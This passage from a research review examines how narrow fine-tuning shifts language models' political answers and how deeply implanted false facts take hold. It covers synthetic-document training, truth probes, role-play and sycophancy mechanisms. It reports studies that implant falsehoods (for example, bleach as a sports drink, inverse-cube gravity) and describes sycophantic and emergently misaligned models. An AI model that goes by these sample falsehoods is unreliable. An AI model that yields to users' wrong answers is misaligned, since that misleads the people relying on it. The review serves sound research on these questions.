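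Tone also affects the size of the shift, which fell by about a third when the same right-leaning economics was written in an assistant's voice. The persona account can explain this, since an answer that sounds like ChatGPT is weaker evidence of a different writer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that behaviour learned under a system prompt close to the model's default persona spread more widely. The two findings could both be true, though they seem to point in opposite directions, because Zhao, Wu and colleagues varied the instructions around the training examples and measured spread to other instructions.

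### The judge and the forced choices

All the shifts above depend on GPT-4.1's judgement of replies from versions of itself. Agreement between model judges varies widely. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), pairs of judges put a reply on the same side (for, against or neutral) only 61 to 72% of the time, while the two judges in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) gave the same label to 94% of answers. Judges that agree can also be wrong. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.63 between the average score of three judges and human ratings of 100 replies.

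Since $\Delta$ is the difference between two scores from the same judge, a constant bias in the judge would cancel out, but a bias that depends on tone would not. The balanced economics data helps control for this because it has the same academic tone. Measured from the balanced variant instead of from GPT-4.1, the two shifts are about −0.15 and +0.25, so tone can't account for the contrast between them.

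Graham and colleagues also turned 159 questions into choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, so that no judge was needed. The right-leaning economics variant chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time, the balanced variant 60% and the left-leaning variant 84%. These results strongly support a difference in political direction between the variants. They don't report GPT-4.1's result before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell how far each variant moved.

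The reported intervals reflect variation between questions, not between training runs, and the researchers appear to have trained one model per dataset. Training with another random seed could change the size of any one shift, but it is much less likely to reverse the overall pattern, because that pattern appeared with several independent datasets.

### Small changes on OpinionQA

On OpinionQA, the score was the similarity of the model's answers to Democrats' answers minus their similarity to Republicans' answers, measured using Wasserstein distance. GPT-4.1 scored +0.05 before fine-tuning, +0.01 after right-leaning economics training and +0.07 after left-leaning economics training.

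These numbers look tiny beside the forced choices, but the score has little room to move. If $W$ is the distance between two answer distributions, and $M$, $D$ and $R$ are the model, Democrats and Republicans, the triangle inequality gives

$$W(M,R) - W(M,D) \le W(D,R).$$

The score therefore cannot exceed the average distance between the two parties' answers, and the parties hardly differ on many poll questions. On a 2020 survey about guns, where they differ a lot, the left-leaning economics variant scored +0.21 and the right-leaning one scored −0.03. On trust in science, both variants scored close to zero.

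The fall to +0.01 may also be partly because the model spread its answers more evenly. After right-leaning training, its similarity to Republicans rose from 0.66 to 0.70, while its similarity to Democrats stayed at 0.71. When a model spreads its answers more evenly, it tends to become more similar to both parties, and the gap between the two similarities tends to shrink. Entropies for each question would show whether this happened, but Graham and colleagues don't report them. Spread alone is a poor explanation for the right-leaning music variant, which ended closer to Republicans than to Democrats, at −0.06.

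### Gemma 3 and mixed training data

The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Training on right-leaning economics moved it by −0.04, and training on left-leaning economics moved it by +0.09. The balanced data moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning data. The forced-choice results were in the expected order. Gemma picked the left-leaning option 39% of the time before training, 21% after right-leaning training, 32% after balanced training and 46% after left-leaning training.

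Gemma may have learned less than GPT-4.1 because its weights were updated fewer times. Both models trained on 200 examples. GPT-4.1 made four passes with one example per step, for 800 updates, while Gemma made eight passes with 16 examples per step, for only 100. In a smaller comparison, doubling Gemma's passes from four to eight slightly increased its shifts.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, give a reason to expect less spread from weaker learning. They trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, and compared how often the trait appeared on the training topic ($p_{\mathrm{ID}}$) and on another topic ($p_{\mathrm{OOD}}$). Under ordinary fine-tuning, the two rates approximately followed

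$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\mathrm{ID}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the two topics. With invented values of −0.5 and 0.6, a model that shows the trait 84% of the time on the training topic shows it 54% of the time elsewhere, and one that shows it 50% of the time shows it 31% of the time elsewhere. Much the same line fitted models from different families. If political lean behaves like this, Gemma's small shift needs no special explanation, but checking would require its scores on economics itself, which Graham and colleagues don't give.

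Mixing general data into the training set weakened the rightward shift more than the leftward one. With one ordinary question about programming or productivity for every economics question, the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 fell by half to +0.10 and remained significant in all ten categories. The rightward shift fell to −0.02 and remained significant in only two. GPT-4.1 leans left to begin with, so right-leaning training has to counteract that lean. Companies that mix their own data with general examples may therefore see a much smaller rightward shift than the one in the main results.

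### Why sports teams gave no clear direction

The answer format probably isn't the main reason these results differ from Terry's. Terry's models answered with a single digit, but the economics models' answers shifted in a clear direction even when they could only answer with a letter. The effect also doesn't require GPT-4.1, since Gemma showed it too. But nobody has tried the economics data on Terry's Qwen model.

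Terry also used only nine questions, each in one wording, while the Gemma test alone used 400 prompts, so a small regional lean could have gone unnoticed. Terry's learning rate was 20 times the one used for Gemma, which may have added noise that hid a weak political signal.

The data seems the most likely explanation. Graham and colleagues' political music dataset is the closest to Terry's, since both consist largely of short statements of taste. It moved GPT-4.1 clearly in both directions, so preferences needn't be about politics to have a political effect. But the music answers came from 100 different questions and included reasons, such as a dislike of filthy lyrics, that reveal a good deal about the speaker. Terry's data repeated one question and gave only names, and a fan of Clemson football, for example, could hold almost any political view.

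When the fine-tuning data is this ambiguous, what a model learns from it may depend on its earlier training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that identical fine-tuning could give two models different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. Such effects can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on documents about a set of trading rules followed them 90% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, but 13% of the time when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured profit instead.

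Adding two or three openly political answers to each of Terry's lists would show whether a similarly small hint is enough for the sports data to shift a model's answers in a consistent political direction. The opposite experiment would cut the music answers down to the artist's name. If "Johnny Cash" alone still moves GPT-4.1 to the right, then names alone can shift a model's political answers, and Terry's result must come from the choice of teams, the model or the training settings.

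## Whether a changed answer is a changed belief: the implanted-fact experiments

Training GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics made its answers about criminal justice more conservative. The model may have come to hold a different view, in whatever sense a model holds views, or it may only have learned to write what a conservative economist would write. Opinion questions are a poor way to tell these apart, because nobody can say what the model ought to answer. Facts are easier to test with, because researchers can train a model to assert something false, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, and then check how much the falsehood affects what else the model writes and does.

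### What a belief should do

Someone who believes a bridge is unsafe will say so however you word the question, and won't drop the claim as soon as a friend looks doubtful. They will also expect more traffic on the next bridge and drive the long way round.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) turned expectations like these into tests of what they call belief depth. A deeply implanted fact should affect how the model performs tasks and reasons about related subjects (generality). It should survive argument and self-scrutiny (robustness). Its representation inside the network should also resemble those of facts the model learned in pretraining. They count action as part of generality, but it should be tested separately because a model can reason from a claim and still not act on it.

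The usual defence of the word "belief" here comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His "intentional stance" treats something as having beliefs when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The word is useful if the single assumption that a model believes cakes bake at 450°F predicts its recipes, its oven software and its estimates of bakery repair costs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use the word this way in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, as shorthand for test results, without claiming that models literally hold beliefs.

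One reason not to call a changed answer a changed belief is that the signs of belief can conflict. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but when they asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly marked the law as false. It's hard to say which response shows what the model believes.

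The belief may also belong to a character rather than to the model. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on text saying that Qwen3 believes something false. The model acted on the falsehood only when its system prompt called it Qwen3. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* recounts a debate about such cases. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than playing it. Jack Lindsey asks whether a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript realizes Kennedy too. The tests below can't settle whose belief it is, but they can show whether a change is confined to a few answers.

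### Training on documents about false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an assistant model. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** Claude wrote 20 system prompts designed to convince the model of the fact, and they kept the one that worked best.
- **Direct editing:** AlphaEdit, an existing technique, changes selected weights so that the model links a subject to a new object, such as the temperature for baking cakes to 450°F.
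- **Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF):** A model writes news articles, textbook pages and other documents from a world where the fact is true. They trained Llama with LoRA on 40,000 of these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring up the fact everywhere.

To test how broadly the models applied an implanted fact, the researchers gave them practical tasks, asked about the fact's consequences, and asked for rough estimates that depended on it indirectly. Prompting and SDF both did well, while direct editing mostly failed, often implanting one consequence of a fact without the others.

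The prompted models often gave up the fact when challenged, while the SDF models mostly kept it. In one test, the system prompt told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer "according to what you actually believe". In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns, and the SDF models often tried to convince that model the fact was true.

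More reasoning didn't help SDF models find the error either. When Slocum and colleagues had a Qwen3-32B model with implanted facts reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, its belief in those facts hardly declined. This is only limited evidence that the belief is deep, because they also found that the model rarely reversed any early conclusion, true or false, later in its reasoning.

### Which facts took hold

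Success depended on how plausible the fact was to begin with. The table summarises the SDF results. Its last column gives the result of the strictest test of the model's internal states, which is explained below.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Behaviour | Internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up | All passed as true |
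| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held up | 3 of 5 passed as true |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up | Detected as false |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Detected as false |

The successes in the first row don't show that training can overturn a belief. The model had no record of those events, and the false versions were often more plausible than what really happened, so even the untrained model tended to accept them. The second and third rows are more informative because the model had seen evidence to the contrary.

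To look inside a model, researchers use truth probes. A probe takes the model's activations at some layer, a long list of numbers $a$, and computes

$$\hat y = \sigma(w \cdot a),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 and $w$ is a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The simplest choice for $w$ is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

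A standard probe, trained on ordinary true and false statements, usually classified the implanted fact as true and the real fact as false. But it did this for both prompted and SDF models, so it couldn't distinguish the two methods, even though only SDF withstood argument.

Slocum and colleagues therefore trained a stricter, "adversarial" probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 subjects they hadn't trained the model on. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 subjects at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones.

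Slocum and colleagues take high accuracy on this test as a sign that the model may still represent the fact as false. But they found that one such probe relied partly on how hypothetical or "normal" a statement seemed. Synthetic documents contain an unusual number of words expressing surprise, so the probe may have detected the style of the training text rather than disbelief.

### Passing the tests by pretending

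A model can easily pass some belief tests without any training. A researcher replicated an earlier set of four tests, on which *Believe It or Not* builds, and told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly and to answer every question as if that were true. The model scored 100% on all four tests, better than a copy fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about honey spoiling. The prompted model stayed at or near 100% even when the prompt also warned of false fine-tuning or stated the true fact.

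Nobody tells the fine-tuned model to pretend, which is a reason to trust its answers more if its training had some other purpose. That reason is weaker when researchers try many training methods and keep the one that scores best, because a method that teaches a model to pretend would score as well as one that changes its beliefs.

The criticism also affects how to interpret the robustness tests. Slocum and colleagues wrote their prompts to convince the model of a fact, whereas the instruction to pretend tells it to keep pretending whatever happens. A model prompted with that instruction might well maintain the claim through the four-turn debate too. Running the debate with it would be a useful control and would take little effort.

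The same researcher looked for a false claim that a model wouldn't keep pretending to believe, and chose the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. In the test questions, users said they were about to drink it. A model that was only pretending might warn them, while one that believed the claim would have no reason to. The test didn't work as planned. The fine-tuned model rarely recommended bleach, and the pretending model scored highest, at about 20%. The training documents may have been poor, since the fine-tuned model also did badly on the ordinary questions.

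Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe a false fact given in its prompt as it would one learned in training. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, each preceded by its fact in a special tag, and then put a new fact in the tag in the prompt. They counted a reply as belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the model met this standard 9% of the time before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

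On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the trained model came close to models trained on one fact each, but it backed down more often when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded it for not citing the tag. This raised its scores further but, as they point out, made the scores less trustworthy, because they had trained the model on what they were measuring.

Their best evidence therefore comes from inside the model. They used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations in the middle of the network into the words they point towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words came up often in the original model when the tag contained a false fact, but in the trained models they came up no more often for false facts than for true ones. The reward never covered these activations directly. Still, the training could have removed the signs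 of doubt from the activations the lens reads without changing every way the model uses the fact.

### Do confident answers move more?

Implanting one false fact through training may also shift related beliefs. A further experiment tested this by implanting three false facts, including the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, in two Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each fact, a truth probe scored 20 statements that the fact made more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated statements, before and after training. Scores that started near 0 or 1 moved more than those that started near 0.5, and they moved towards the middle. The average rank correlation between a statement's starting score and its change was −0.67 for the likelier statements and −0.39 for the negations.

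This pattern could appear even if confident beliefs are no less stable than others. A score of 0.99 has almost no room to rise, and the relative size of two changes depends on the scale. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 and a fall from 0.55 to 0.51 are both 4 percentage points, but in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the first is about ten times as large (1.65 against 0.16).

Regression to the mean also produces a negative correlation. Suppose each score is a stable value plus an unrelated error, and training changes only the error. A statement that started very high probably had a positive error, so its next score will tend to be lower. If $r$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable values, the correlation between the starting score and the change is

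$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}.$$

With $r = 0.7$ this gives −0.39, the same as for the negations. Getting −0.67 would take an $r$ of about 0.1, which would mean the scores were nearly all error. The unrelated statements are a better check, because regression to the mean should affect them too, and they showed no systematic trend. So regression to the mean probably isn't the whole explanation, unless the unrelated statements' starting scores covered a much narrower range.

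A general blurring of the probe's scores could account for more of the pattern. In the 8B model, the gap between the average scores for a separate set of obviously true and obviously false statements was 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards. If blurring mixes each score with 0.5, giving $p' = (1-\lambda)p + \lambda/2$, each score changes by $\lambda(\tfrac12 - p)$, so scores near 0 or 1 move most even if all the beliefs are equally stable. Training on ordinary dialogue caused no blurring, but training on mathematical reasoning narrowed the gap to 0.75, so blurring doesn't require false content.

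Statements that started with a high probability became less likely, even when the false fact should have made them more likely. Blurring also fits this result, whereas belief in the false fact would not explain it. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that training on one falsehood disturbs other answers, but much weaker evidence that confidence itself makes a belief fragile.

If a model starts out 99% sure of an answer, that confidence does not protect the answer from new training data that directly contradicts it. Each example pushes the answer's score in proportion to the gap between the model's probability and the target, which is 0.99 for a contradicting example and only 0.01 for an agreeing one.

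If the training is about something else, confidence does help an answer resist change. A change of 1 in the log-odds takes an answer from 50% to 27%, but from 99% only to 97%. Bringing 99% down to 50% takes a change of 4.6. Terry's starting model was at least 99% sure of most of its political answers, so where the sports-tuned variants spread them widely, training must have changed the underlying scores a lot. A near-certain answer is far from a tie under the current weights, but we can't tell from this how far the next round of training will move those weights.

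### Bets, evidence and challenges

A belief should also guide action. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven assistant models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They recorded each model's probability for an event, then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet.

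If a model gives an event 70% and the market gives it 60%, the model should bet on the event. To maximise the logarithm of its money, it should stake a fraction

$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of its capital, where $p$ is its own probability and $m$ is the market's. Here that is a quarter.

Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in more than half of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, so they understood the task. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from the logarithm of the money to the money itself, the models mostly bet the same way as before, so their bets were consistent with each other but not with the probabilities they had given.

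The test has a flaw, though. The models gave their probabilities before seeing the market's, and the betting prompt then told them the market was fair. Someone who believed this might revise their own estimate and see little reason to bet. The prompt also told the models to bet in line with their beliefs, which makes the mismatch between their probabilities and their bets harder to excuse, but asking for the probability again after showing the market price would have made the comparison cleaner.

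Models also handled new evidence badly. Pal and colleagues gave them part of a patient's measurements, asked for the probability of diabetes, and then added the rest. They also asked how likely the new measurements were if the patient did or didn't have diabetes, and used the answers to calculate the updated probability by Bayes' rule. The model's own updated answer typically differed from the calculated one by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model but GPT-4o, the calculated probability predicted the diagnosis better than the model's own update did, so these models had useful information that they didn't use in their final answers.

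Finally, they told models that their answers were wrong and checked whether the models defended confident answers more often than uncertain ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means defence always rises with confidence, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it was most likely to abandon its most confident answers. Good calibration didn't guarantee that a model would act on its probabilities either, though seven models are too few to measure that relationship well.

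### What a model represents and what it answers

When fine-tuning changes an answer, it may have changed the information inside the model or only how the model turns that information into an answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) distinguished these possibilities by asking six pretrained models and their assistant versions whether people or AI had written a set of German texts. Laubrock scored the answers with $d'$, which is 0 when a model can't tell the two kinds of text apart and negative when it labels them the wrong way round.

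Probes on the models' activations separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ between 1.35 and 3.70 depending on the kind of text. The models' own answers often had a $d'$ near or below zero, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average. In two models with saved checkpoints, most of the drop on textbook summaries came during supervised fine-tuning, the stage where Bhatia and colleagues saw the largest ordinary shifts in stance.

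Laubrock then copied activations between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of a model while it processed a prompt. Halfway through the network, copying the activations at the question after the text transferred the whole difference between the versions, while copying those at the text changed nothing. In Apertus, one of the two models, the pretrained version's $d'$ fell to −0.42 when the question's activations were copied and stayed at 0.43 when the text's were. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model uses the text when it processes the question, although in Apertus's lower layers the text's own activations also contributed.

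A simple classifier using word frequencies identified who wrote the texts as well as the probes did, so the probes may have found information that was present in the text but that the models never used to identify the writer. The results therefore don't establish that the models had internally identified who wrote the texts and gave a different answer.

Laubrock's other task, judging statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", avoids that objection better, because counting words won't show where Bokaro is. Probes could classify these statements as true or false almost perfectly in every model. Several pretrained models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers.

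A small amount of data could also determine which way a model's answers changed. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to 20,000 ordinary conversations and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the mixture. The model became better at recognising AI-written newspaper and textbook passages, but its answers on chat messages were reversed, apparently because the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chats.

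Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found a similar division in how models come to agree with users. They studied factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly until the user stated a wrong answer. A few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) carried the user's opinion several layers before other heads retrieved the answer. Replacing the output of four of these early heads with their output from a prompt without the opinion cut the rate of agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%.

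Both groups of heads already existed in the pretrained model. The heads that retrieve answers had nearly the same effect before and after post-training, while the effect of the heads that carry opinions grew by about a third across all the early heads. The effect of the ten strongest more than doubled, but Chen and colleagues picked those ten for their strength after post-training, which exaggerates the growth. They also had to use a different prompt format for the pretrained model. With those reservations, post-training seems to have increased the influence of the user's opinion without changing how the model looks up the fact.

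When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads became important, some of which appeared to suppress the original answer. So when a model changes its answer in a robustness test that relies on such challenges, the cause may be social pressure rather than a weaker belief in the claim.

The same method could show what changed in Terry's variants. A researcher could copy the starting model's activations at the words of a political question into a variant. If the variant's answers were still as spread out as before, the sports training probably changed how the model produces an answer rather than how it represents gay marriage or immigration.

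### Playing Darwin

The persona explanation of fine-tuning also predicts that a model can take on a character's opinions without changing what it treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and false statements the character would have rejected.

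They trained Llama 3.3 70B in several ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 300 answers in character, about as much data as many of the opinion experiments used. Open Character Training, a more thorough method, adds preference optimization and has the model write about itself in character. For comparison, they tested models with emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice. In the table, the probe score runs from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones.

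| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the false claim when challenged | Reasons from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on answers given in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time. But when someone challenged the character's false beliefs, it usually withdrew them, often while staying in character. When the challenged claims were true both in the character's time and today, it defended them 65% of the time, so it wasn't simply giving in to pressure.

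The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it uses different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, and its probe figure covers only the two categories that moved most. Even so, a version trained on the same amount of character data with the same recipe changed less than the misaligned model. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

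The probe may also track how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it. A statement's score only weakly predicted whether the character-trained model would defend it (correlation 0.21). Sturgeon and colleagues also found that prompting hardly changed the probe's readings, whereas Slocum and colleagues' prompts usually led their standard probe to classify false statements as true. The prompts' different purposes may explain this. Sturgeon and colleagues asked the model to play a part, such as Darwin, while Slocum and colleagues tried to convince it that something was true.

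### From facts to values

Slocum and colleagues didn't test normative beliefs, and not all of their methods would work for such beliefs. Researchers could easily reword the questions and challenge the model's answers. They could just as easily test whether the model acts on a belief by giving it a task that involves a trade-off, such as choosing which sources to cite in a report on immigration.

Checking whether a model reasons from a belief works less well for opinions than for facts. If cakes bake at 450°F, ovens wear out faster, and a model that accepts the first claim but denies the second has made a mistake. Few such consequences follow from supporting legal euthanasia, so a model that combines this view with others in an unusual way may still hold all of them.

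Standing firm is also harder to interpret for opinions than for facts. A model that abandons a true fact after a bad argument has clearly made a mistake, but a person who changes their mind about the death penalty after a good argument may be reasoning well. A fair test would have to compare good arguments with pushback that gives no reasons, and people disagree about which arguments are good.

Truth probes are the least suitable test for values, because researchers train them on statements with known answers, and there is no agreed list of true and false statements about abortion. A truth probe applied to "abortion should be legal" might pick up how common the sentence is or how factual it sounds. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe for what a character would endorse, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, so neither probe can replace the other.

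Opinion questions have no true answer, so the natural comparison is with the starting model. One could measure how firmly the starting model defends its answer of 9 on gay marriage and how that answer affects its advice and choices, then test whether a fine-tuned variant treats its new answer the same way. If the variant gives up the new answer at the first challenge and still advises people as the starting model does, the training has probably changed little beyond the answer itself.

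Values may nonetheless be easier to implant deeply than false facts. Most of the false facts that failed to implant deeply contradicted the rest of the model's knowledge. Pretraining text contains sincere, detailed arguments for nearly every position on abortion or immigration, so a newly trained opinion would have support in what the model had already learned. Nobody seems to have tested this by training a model on documents that presuppose a value, as synthetic documents presuppose a false fact, and then running the full set of tests on it.
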